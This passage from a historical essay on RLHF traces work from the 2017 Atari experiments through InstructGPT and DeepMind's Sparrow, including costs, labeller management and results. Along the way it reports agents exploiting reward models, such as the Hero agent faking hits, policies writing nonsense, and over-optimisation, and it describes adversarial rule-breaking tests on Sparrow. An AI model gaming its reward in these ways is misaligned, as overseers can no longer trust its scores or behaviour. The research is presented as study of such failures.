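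computing: $700 ÷ 30 days ≈ $23, which they round to $25

labelling: 5 hours × $7.25 ≈ $36

total for one run ≈ $61

The wage is a reference figure, and the contractors may have earned more. At $20 an hour the labelling would have cost $100, still little for a research project. Christiano and colleagues argued that further reductions in the number of judgements would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling. Halving the number of judgements would reduce the total only from $61 to $43.

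The reward model made the labelling affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that it cut human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000. Without it, labelling for a single game would have cost about $36,000.

One run is not a research project, so the cost of the whole set is a better test. The following estimate assumes that the team tried every altered version of the algorithm on all seven Atari games:

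| Atari experiments | Runs |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | 7 games × 1 = 7 |
| Synthetic feedback, at three amounts | 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 |
| True score | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| Five altered versions of the algorithm | 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 |
| Total | 196 |

At $25 each, 196 runs cost about $4,900. By the same reasoning, there were about 400 robot runs. These used much smaller networks, but even at $25 each they would add only about $10,000. The computing for the published experiments therefore cost at most about $15,000.

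Research also involves many unpublished runs. If the team did ten times as many runs as it reported, the upper estimate would rise to $150,000. That is three times Christiano's grant from the Future of Life Institute but less than half of Russell's. Rahtz spent about $850 on his smaller project, besides using his university's computers, and guessed that $25,000 in credit would let one person stop worrying about computing costs.

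Computing power was therefore not the scarce input in 2017. A doctoral student with no budget would have found the trial and error expensive, but a funded university group could have paid for it. OpenAI's computers more plausibly helped by saving time. One machine would take more than six months to complete 196 day-long runs, while 20 machines could finish them in ten days. These figures apply only to games and simulated robots, and the calculation was different for later work on language models.

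### Finding and managing the labellers

The labelling was cheap but needed organising. Contractors signed up for time slots in a shared spreadsheet, opened web addresses the team sent them, and compared clips using the arrow keys. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues thank four of them: Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards and Heather Tran.

Labelling also had to keep pace with training. One robot progressed irregularly because a contractor did not follow the usual schedule. Christiano and colleagues suggested that a better system for outsourcing the labelling might solve some of these problems.

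University researchers could have done all of this too. They often pay people to take part in experiments, and each game needed only five hours of someone's time. OpenAI's advantage was that it could treat labelling as part of the engineering and have an employee on hand when the website failed. A researcher working alone would have had to do that job as well as everything else.

Harder tasks were likely to need more labelling. On the day of the announcement, The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) noted that teaching an AI system to cook a meal or send emails would require more human feedback and could become expensive. On such tasks, an organisation able to employ labellers month after month would have an advantage it lacked with Atari.

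### Press coverage and sceptical colleagues

OpenAI and DeepMind also brought the work far more attention than academic papers usually get. *Wired* ran the headline "Two Giants Of AI Team Up To Head Off The Robot Apocalypse". As Amodei recalled it to Wiblin, his favourite headline was about what a "back flipping noodle" could teach readers about AI safety. *Wired*'s headline was about who had done the work, so a university group with the same algorithm could have offered journalists the backflip but not that story.

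Whether developers adopted the method probably depended much more on readers inside the laboratories than on newspaper readers. Amodei told Wiblin that he had meant both "Concrete Problems" and the human-feedback paper to show doubtful colleagues that practical safety research was possible. Some said they now understood what he had meant by safety work. Others said the work was ordinary machine learning and they couldn't see how it related to more advanced AI.

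The second reaction was unwelcome as a judgment of the paper's contribution to safety, but it may have helped the method spread. People who build AI systems can use a technique that looks like ordinary machine learning without first accepting an argument about future risks. A university group could have reached the same people by publishing a paper, but would have had more trouble getting them to work on the next version. At OpenAI, Christiano was already trying the method on a language model with Alec Radford by mid-2017.

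## From game-playing agents to InstructGPT

Christiano meant to move from games to language quickly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls planning to apply the 2017 method to language models and then, around the end of 2018, try an early version of amplification on them. His larger plan depended on language because amplification requires an agent to exchange questions and answers with a person, which an agent that only plays Pong cannot do. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike each led part of the work before OpenAI made InstructGPT the standard model for its customers in January 2022.

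### The prototype and Irving's team

Alec Radford, who helped Christiano build the 2017 prototype, was later first author of the papers on OpenAI's language models GPT and GPT-2. The prototype used an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The transformer, the design behind GPT and its successors, had not come out yet. Christiano recalls only that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. The likely reason is that people can only choose between things the policy already does. A robot moving at random will sometimes move in the right direction, but a weak language model learns little when people choose between two bad answers.

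Irving, who arrived at OpenAI in the same months, was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important area to study. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Other OpenAI researchers were still developing GPT-2, so the team had to build much of its own software for training models of that size.

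This period offers some of the better evidence that OpenAI's backing mattered. The prototype had failed to impress its builders, and the next published result was two years away, but OpenAI let the team grow. A doctoral student or a researcher on a small grant would have had more reason to switch topics. The team also worked alongside the people building the language models it needed.

### What had to change for text

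The team published its first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team now started with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, instead of a policy that acted at random. GPT-2 could already write fluent English because of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next fragment of a large amount of text. People only had to steer this existing ability, which took fairly few judgements. The reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, since it too had to understand text, so both parts of the system depended on having a good language model.

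In the Atari experiments, the reward model scored every moment of play. For text, it gives a single score to the complete answer, given the request, and the preference formula from 2017 compares those scores. This suits language because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph, so it makes little sense to score words separately. It also makes learning harder, because one score doesn't show which of the policy's several dozen choices were good.

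Ziegler and colleagues also changed how people judged the model's answers. Labellers picked the best of four answers to each request, so that they read the request only once for all four. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as the model improved, much as Christiano had predicted in "Efficient feedback".

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

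A fluent policy can lose its fluency during training. The reward model was trained only on text like the original model's, so its scores for very different text are unreliable. If the policy writes strange text that happens to score well, training makes such text more likely. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a policy for cheerful text without any safeguard against this, and it wrote passages such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

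Their safeguard was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(answer) is the probability that the policy in training gives this answer, and π₀(answer) is the probability that the original model would have given it. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two models are equally likely to give the answer, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The penalty grows as the answer becomes more likely under the policy than under the original model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

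Suppose that β is 0.05, a value OpenAI used in later work, and that the policy is choosing between two summaries of 40 fragments each. One is sensible, and the other is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Sensible summary | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score, r | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| How much likelier the policy makes each fragment | 1.1 times | 4.5 times |
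| Logarithm for the whole summary | 40 × ln 1.1 = 3.8 | 40 × ln 4.5 = 60.2 |
| Penalty | 0.05 × 3.8 = 0.19 | 0.05 × 60.2 = 3.01 |
| Final reward, R | 1.81 | 0.99 |

The sensible summary has the higher total, although the reward model gave it only half the nonsense summary's score. With β at 0.01, the sensible summary would total 1.96 and the nonsense 3.40, so training would push the policy towards the nonsense. A very large β can instead stop the policy from improving. A dull summary that the original model would have written anyway might score 0.5 with no penalty. With β at 0.5, the sensible summary's total falls to about 0.1, so the policy gets a higher total by staying as it was.

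The penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied, because a policy that always gave the same answer would be far from the original model. In the 2019 study's simpler tasks, labellers judged only the style of a text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent.

Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to Natasha Jaques and others, who used it in 2017 to tune a model with rewards based on music theory, and again in 2019 with rewards based on human reactions in conversation. They also mention that a group led by Florian Böhm learned a reward for summaries from human ratings while OpenAI was doing its own work.

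### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues tried four tasks. In two of them, the policy continued an excerpt from a book for a sentence or so, in a way that was either cheerful or vividly descriptive. Training on these two tasks worked well with only 5,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The policy generated two million continuations during training, or 400 for each of the 5,000 comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made little difference.

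The researchers also trained a policy on the output of a program that had learned to recognise positive product reviews. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time, which supports Amodei's earlier advice to use real people. The program was a poor substitute for human judgement even though cheerfulness is easier to define than a backflip.

The other two tasks were to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Trained with 60,000 human labels, the policy mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and its main skill was skipping greetings and other irrelevant openings. Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers". Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to those written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. However, they slightly preferred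 the first three sentences of the original to the policy's summaries.

Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a policy trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries, the figures were only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so a policy that copied was partly doing what its labellers had asked.

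That doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to good summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some labellers were taking a shortcut. Labellers could spot a copied sentence much faster than they could check a paraphrase, so those who mainly looked for copying could work quickly. On four-way choices, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40%.

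Here the reward model seems to have predicted the labellers' choices quite well, but those choices did not reflect what the researchers wanted, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped. In the robot gripper case, by contrast, a misleading view had fooled attentive evaluators.

The researchers blamed their own system as well. They had collected labels continuously while the policy trained, as in 2017, and the labelling company Scale AI had to return answers almost immediately. By the time Scale AI identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already shaped the reward model. A fault in any part of the system also stopped the whole run.

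One such fault came from a code change that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever labellers liked least. The text stayed fluent because the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages, and the policy soon wrote only such passages, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested that labellers should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line.

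### Better labels and an exploitable reward model

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next study was *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published in September 2020. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) name Christiano as team lead and thank Irving for his guidance on earlier versions of the project. They trained only on Reddit posts, dropping the news articles because copying works too well on them. They also used larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

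Most of the improvement in the data came from managing the labellers differently. The team stopped collecting labels while the model was training and instead sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, which left time to check the results. It hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour and gave them a paid training course. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes made video calls to discuss disagreements. They dismissed the worst labellers. Before seeing a post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which made ambiguities easier to notice.

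Labellers now agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Each comparison was between two summaries, so guessing would have produced 50% agreement, and the figure is not directly comparable with the one from 2019. The training data contained 64,832 comparisons and took labellers thousands of hours. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes on average, compared with three to five seconds for the Atari clips.

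The results were much stronger. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback did better still. Part of its lead came from writing longer summaries, but labellers preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time after the researchers controlled for length. It also summarised news articles well without having trained on any.

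Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models imitated whatever Reddit users had written, whereas the models trained with human feedback learned from carefully managed labellers. A fairer test would have spent the same money on excellent example summaries, but the team could not afford to collect them. The study shows that human feedback made summaries better, but not how much of the improvement required a reward model.

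Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing a policy too strongly for reward. They trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually a higher predicted score meant a worse summary.

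The penalty limits this problem, but the reward model is still wrong about unfamiliar text. The researchers have to stop optimising at the right point, and they need fresh human judgements to find it. The result also served Christiano's original purpose of making it possible to study how the method fails.

The team also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%, which helps explain why a laboratory with large models had an advantage. Beyond a certain point, an outsider with plenty of labels and a small model would have gained more from a larger model than from more labels.

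### Lowe's production effort and Leike's arrival

Christiano thought the summarisation work had made the method look ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Lowe, who had worked on the summarisation study, eventually led this effort, which split off into a separate team. Others stayed on research closer to amplification, including a project on summarising whole books.

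By then OpenAI had GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Tom Brown, the engineer from the 2017 team, was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI sold access to the model through its API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive the continuation. But customers often wanted an answer rather than a continuation. Leike gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with similar requests about the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because on a web page one such request could well follow another. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

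Customers had learned to work around this by writing their requests as the beginning of a document, and they seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Lowe's team therefore had no stock of instructions to train on, so it asked labellers to write some, partly based on the uses people had described when applying for API access. The team trained a first model on example answers alone, and OpenAI released it to customers as a trial version in January 2021.

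Christiano left OpenAI that month or soon after, and Leike came from DeepMind to take over his team. An early InstructGPT was therefore already reaching customers at about the time Leike arrived. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) names Lowe and Leike as the team leads and lists Christiano as a primary author for work he did before leaving.

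By 2021 the project did not depend on any one person, since it had continued through these handovers after the two people who had done most to start it left. Only Christiano and Jeff Wu were authors on all three language studies. Some of the knowledge also stayed with the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues thank at least six whom the summarisation team had also thanked.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

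Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The new requests, unlike the summaries, could be about almost any subject, including violence, sex and politics. Candidates took a test that measured how well they recognised sensitive material and how often they agreed with the researchers about which answers were best. Most of those hired were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

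Training then had three stages:

1. Labellers wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by supervised fine-tuning.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model practised answering requests, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of the first stage.

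| Stage | Training prompts written by labellers | Training prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. The figure of 11,295 somewhat overstates how much the labellers wrote, because the team built several prompts out of a single instruction and its examples. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,207 prompts yielded at least 199,000 comparisons. The last stage needed prompts but no human answers.

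The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. This took less compute than a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which they had found could be unstable to train.

Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when the researchers added a few well-chosen examples to each request to GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who had.

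On tasks where answers should have used only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but showed no improvement on tests of social bias. When asked to write something toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. It could also accept a question's false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it described the theories of unnamed experts before saying that there was no hard evidence.

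In the comparison most relevant to the history of RLHF, labellers preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model about 73% of the time over the one that had gone through only the first stage. This is a large difference, but the finished model had also benefited from the rankings, which covered more than twice as many prompts as the example answers. As in 2020, nobody tested what would have happened if the labellers had spent all their time writing examples.

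Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some standard academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would not adopt a technique with a high one. They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage, which worked better than strengthening the penalty for drifting but did not eliminate the loss.

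### The cost of fine-tuning and the cost of GPT-3

In 2017, computing was not the main constraint, since an Atari run needed only a day on one rented graphics chip. The language studies needed far more computing. Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 chip-days on reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model. At the 2017 rental price of about $23 a day, a single run would cost roughly $7,400, and the chips were probably newer and more expensive. A well-funded university group could still have afforded it.

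Ouyang and colleagues' figures for InstructGPT show where most of the computation went. The figures are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a whole day.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 175-billion-parameter model | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, 175-billion-parameter model | 60 | 1.6% |

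A laboratory with 100 chips, each performing 30 trillion calculations per second, could do both kinds of fine-tuning in about three weeks, but would need more than three years to pretrain GPT-3. These figures leave out failed runs and the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues write, however, that even with the experimental runs and human data included, the work cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

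The scarce resource was therefore access to the large model. OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 through the API but did not publish its parameters, which reinforcement learning has to change. A university with the labellers, the algorithm and three weeks of computing would still have had no model of that kind to train. Limited access also affected the earlier studies, though less severely. Ziegler and colleagues released their code in 2019, but the public version worked only with a model of 124 million parameters, about a sixth the size of theirs.

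The success of the smallest InstructGPT complicates this conclusion. If pretraining compute is proportional to model size, a model with 1.3 billion parameters needs about 27 petaflop/s-days, which some outsiders could have afforded. The reward model, with 6 billion parameters, would have needed about 125. Somebody without GPT-3 could thus have built a small assistant that labellers preferred to GPT-3. But the larger versions of InstructGPT contained more knowledge and performed better, and they were the versions OpenAI had to sell.

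An outsider would also have lacked OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI knew this from the requests customers sent to its product, and the trial version of InstructGPT brought in more requests to train on.

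### What customers received in January 2022

On 27 January 2022, Lowe and Leike announced in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT was now the default language model on the company's API. They described this as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product. Selected customers had been trying InstructGPT during 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*.

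In a footnote to the announcement, Lowe and Leike wrote that the models on the API had learned from the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different training method" that they would describe later. OpenAI has since disclosed that it fine-tuned those models on answers written by people and on answers from earlier models that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. This is supervised fine-tuning, with human ratings used to select the examples. It uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is not RLHF in the strict sense, though RLHF may have trained some of the earlier models that supplied the answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model for a later version, text-davinci-003.

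Many people had assumed the default models were the ones in the paper. In a forum post titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, one writer called this a definitive case of lying. Another replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that anyone who did not read its documentation very carefully could easily have misunderstood. The second view seems fairer, since the footnote was there from the first day. But the main text credited RLHF with the improvement, and readers could not tell how large the "slight" difference was.

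The disclosure weakens one argument for the importance of RLHF. OpenAI's researchers used the full method to train InstructGPT, and their comparisons show that labellers liked the result. But customers seem to have adopted models that OpenAI had trained on human judgements more simply. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called the difference between the supervised version and text-davinci-003 modest. The commercial success of InstructGPT in early 2022 is therefore good evidence for the value of human feedback but much weaker evidence for the value of learning a reward from it.

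### What remained of the essays

The research version of InstructGPT kept the central idea of the 2014 essay, that people's judgements can replace a written goal. It also kept the reward model and the comparisons from "Efficient feedback".

InstructGPT was closer in one respect to the approval-directed agent than the Atari player had been. The Atari policy could accept a low reward now for a higher one later, but InstructGPT's training episodes ended after a single answer, so nothing that happened afterwards could affect the reward. If the whole answer counts as one action, the policy learned to take the action its labellers would probably rate highest, which is nearly Arthur's rule.

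But InstructGPT largely lacked the kind of overseer the essays described. Hugh had hours and AI assistants to help him work out what he himself wanted. A contractor at OpenAI worked alone, was usually the only person to judge a given set of answers, and had to guess what a stranger had meant by a request. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They followed written instructions from the researchers, so the model learned a mixture of the contractors' preferences and OpenAI's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that these were the right people to ask.

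In "Efficient feedback", Christiano complained that people who write example answers rarely show a system how to admit ignorance. OpenAI later told its labellers to reward humility when training InstructGPT, but the model came to hedge too much. For example, it said there was no way to predict accurately what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the labellers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

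Commercial aims entered mainly through customers' requests. Neither Christiano nor Irving had taken up the work to improve a product, and the first two language studies used books, news and Reddit. From 2021, OpenAI's customers determined what most of the training was about. These customers were not representative of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. A customer's interests could also differ from those of the people using its software. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its users to spend as long as possible on its platform.

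The researchers' decisions about conflicting aims also suited a product. In training, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the user asked for something harmful. In the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. They left teaching the model when to refuse for later work, partly because the same text can be harmful in one setting and useful in another.

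Ouyang and colleagues also made an economic case for the method. They argued that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers had in mind, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. A manager could accept that argument without sharing Christiano's worries about advanced AI.

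## DeepMind's part, and how both laboratories use human feedback now

Half of the 2017 paper's authors worked at DeepMind. Yet in September 2022, eight months after OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers, DeepMind's chatbot trained on human feedback was still a research project. DeepMind had skilled researchers, computing power and an early start, so the delay suggests that the method needed more than these.

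### How DeepMind came to share in the 2017 paper

During 2016, researchers from DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute met every week and held monthly seminars on technical AI safety, according to the institute's *Annual Review 2016*. Their best-known joint paper, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the institute, was about how to interrupt a learning system repeatedly without the system learning from the interruptions. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, promoted it on Twitter. Legg therefore publicly supported safety research before the work with OpenAI appeared.

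The institute hired Jan Leike that year, and he left for DeepMind after about six months. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he had gone to Oxford to do theory, then decided that experiments were more valuable and that DeepMind was a better place to do them. DeepMind's technical safety team was very small then, and all three of the company's founders interviewed him. In 2016 he had already worked with two of the institute's researchers and David Krueger on a paper about agents that incur a penalty when they observe their rewards, a problem close to Christiano's semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

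The meetings, Leike's move and Legg's co-authorship of the 2017 paper are all on record, but how the joint project began is less clear. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues describe the paper as the first result of a wider collaboration with OpenAI, but they don't say who proposed the collaboration. The institute's review does not mention the project. The Oxford meetings may have led Leike to DeepMind, but he had other connections there. Orseau co-authored one of his 2016 papers, and Leike's doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had also supervised Legg. Christiano was also an associate of the Oxford institute, so he and Leike could have met through it, but that is a guess.

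Legg's backing is also partly inferred. He was an author of the 2017 paper and both 2018 follow-up papers, and having a founder as an author probably makes it easier for a project to get staff and computers. This would have mattered because Leike later recalled thinking the team would more likely than not fail to get the method working well in the time it had. But co-authorship does not show that Legg overruled anyone or found resources Leike would otherwise have lacked.

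Philanthropy had a slight, indirect connection to DeepMind's work, because donors partly funded the Oxford institute where Leike spent those six months. The institute raised £1.4 million in new pledges in 2016. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that the shortage of qualified people in technical AI safety was so much larger than the shortage of funding that he wouldn't worry about adding more money.

### Recordings of human play

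The two laboratories continued to work together for at least another year. Four researchers from DeepMind and two from OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, wrote the follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which used recordings of human play as well as comparisons.

The agent began by imitating recordings of an expert game tester. It then practised on a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. The researchers used nine games, including three in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. A program supplied most of the comparisons, and the recordings had very different effects from game to game:

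| Game | Effect of adding recordings to comparisons |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Without recordings, the agent made no progress. |
| Hero | Without recordings, extra comparisons did not help. |
| Q*bert | With recordings, 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 without them. |
| BeamRider, Breakout, Pong | The recordings made no significant difference. |
| Enduro | The recordings did harm, because the expert played relatively badly. |

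Recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and the agent outplayed the human expert in Pong and Enduro. InstructGPT's training later followed the same order, imitation first, then learned rewards.

Feedback from real people was often worse than feedback from the program. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised the character's death, although the game's score does not. They also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably to encourage it, but the agent learned to repeat the same fruitless movements. The researchers called these traps "reward pits".

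The researchers also trained new agents on fixed reward models from successful runs. In three games, the new agents did much worse than the originals because they exploited errors in the reward model that nobody was correcting. In Hero, where players score by shooting spiders, an agent learned to stand beside a spider, fire, and turn away so that the shot missed, and the reward model kept crediting it with a hit. The researchers saw agents persistently exploit the reward model only when the feedback had stopped, which supports the 2017 finding that people should keep judging throughout training.

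### Agents that help people judge

In November 2018, Leike, Legg and four others at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which turned these experiments into a research programme. The programme rests on the assumptions that a model can learn accurately enough what a user intends and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

The second assumption fails when the result is too complicated to judge. The proposed remedy was recursive reward modelling, in which people train agents to help them evaluate other agents. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gave the example of an agent that designs computer chips:

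1. The agent produces a design that no person could fully understand.
2. The user lists what matters about a chip, such as its speed and how hot it gets.
3. For each item, the user trains a helper agent to assess the design and report on it. If a report is itself too hard to check, the user trains further helpers in the same way.
4. The user reads the reports and judges the design. A reward model learns to predict these judgements and trains the designer.

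Leike acknowledged that this proposal shares a lot of structure with Christiano's amplification and distillation. In both, errors could accumulate from one level to the next, and Leike said that his team had not yet done much work on this problem.

In December 2019 the recursive part was still only an idea. Leike said a good test needs a task that current systems can perform but that is too hard for an unaided person to judge, and few tasks meet both conditions. For example, a weak chess player might judge checkmates with help from an agent that coloured the threatened squares. But machines could already play chess, so he thought there were easier ways to study the same errors.

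Leike and his co-authors called the question of whose intentions an agent should learn obviously important, but left it aside. They required that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than unaligned ones, since developers would otherwise have a reason to build the unaligned ones. OpenAI's researchers had the same worry when they measured InstructGPT's "alignment tax".

### Sparrow's rules and evidence

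DeepMind applied human feedback to conversation in Sparrow, a chatbot built on its 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. Irving, who had started OpenAI's language work, was the last-named author. The researchers made two changes to help people judge Sparrow's responses.

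For Sparrow, DeepMind's researchers broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. In one task, a labeller received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had. A rule model learned to predict violations from these records. In another task, labellers chose the best of several replies, and a preference model learned from their choices in the usual way.

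Glaese and colleagues found that labellers agreed more when they judged conversations against specific harm rules than when they judged whether a conversation was harmful in general. Agreement was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general question, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The general question was still useful because it revealed harms that no rule covered.

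Sparrow could also search Google and show the labeller a passage supporting its reply. This dealt with Christiano's 2016 concern that an overseer may lack information the system has. When Sparrow gave evidence, labellers judged its reply both plausible and supported 78% of the time. Those replies were not necessarily true, since a web page can support a false claim. In a small separate check of ordinary conversations, the researchers rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

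Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four of them using search results, and sent the one with the highest combined score:

score = exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(p̄)) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the preference model's score for the reply, p̄ is that model's average score, and each q is the predicted chance that the reply obeys one of the n rules. If there are 23 rules, a reply with an average preference score that is certain to obey them all scores 0.50. A second reply, whose preference score is one point higher, is certain to obey 22 rules but has only a 10% chance of obeying the last. It scores 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.66, so Sparrow would send the second reply. When there are many rules, a likely breach of one barely lowers the score.

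The reward in reinforcement learning was the sum of the preference score and the average rule score. The finished system broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where people tried to make it do so. Its compliance with the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice did not improve. Glaese and colleagues suggested that this was because they had collected less data on those rules to protect labellers' wellbeing, because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support forbidden medical answers, and because many of the people choosing the best reply had never worked with the rules.

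Training also made some biases worse. On a test of ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, the bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow giving fewer "I don't know" answers. This kind of bias can arise without any single reply breaking a rule, so labellers who judge one conversation at a time are unlikely to catch it.

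Using a learned reward model to choose between answers achieved most of the improvement in the quality of Sparrow's evidence, even without reinforcement learning. When the reward model picked the best of eight replies, the supervised version gave supported and plausible answers 76% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained by reinforcement learning, a difference within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning did help on the combined measure of labellers' preferences and resistance to attack.

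### Why OpenAI reached customers first

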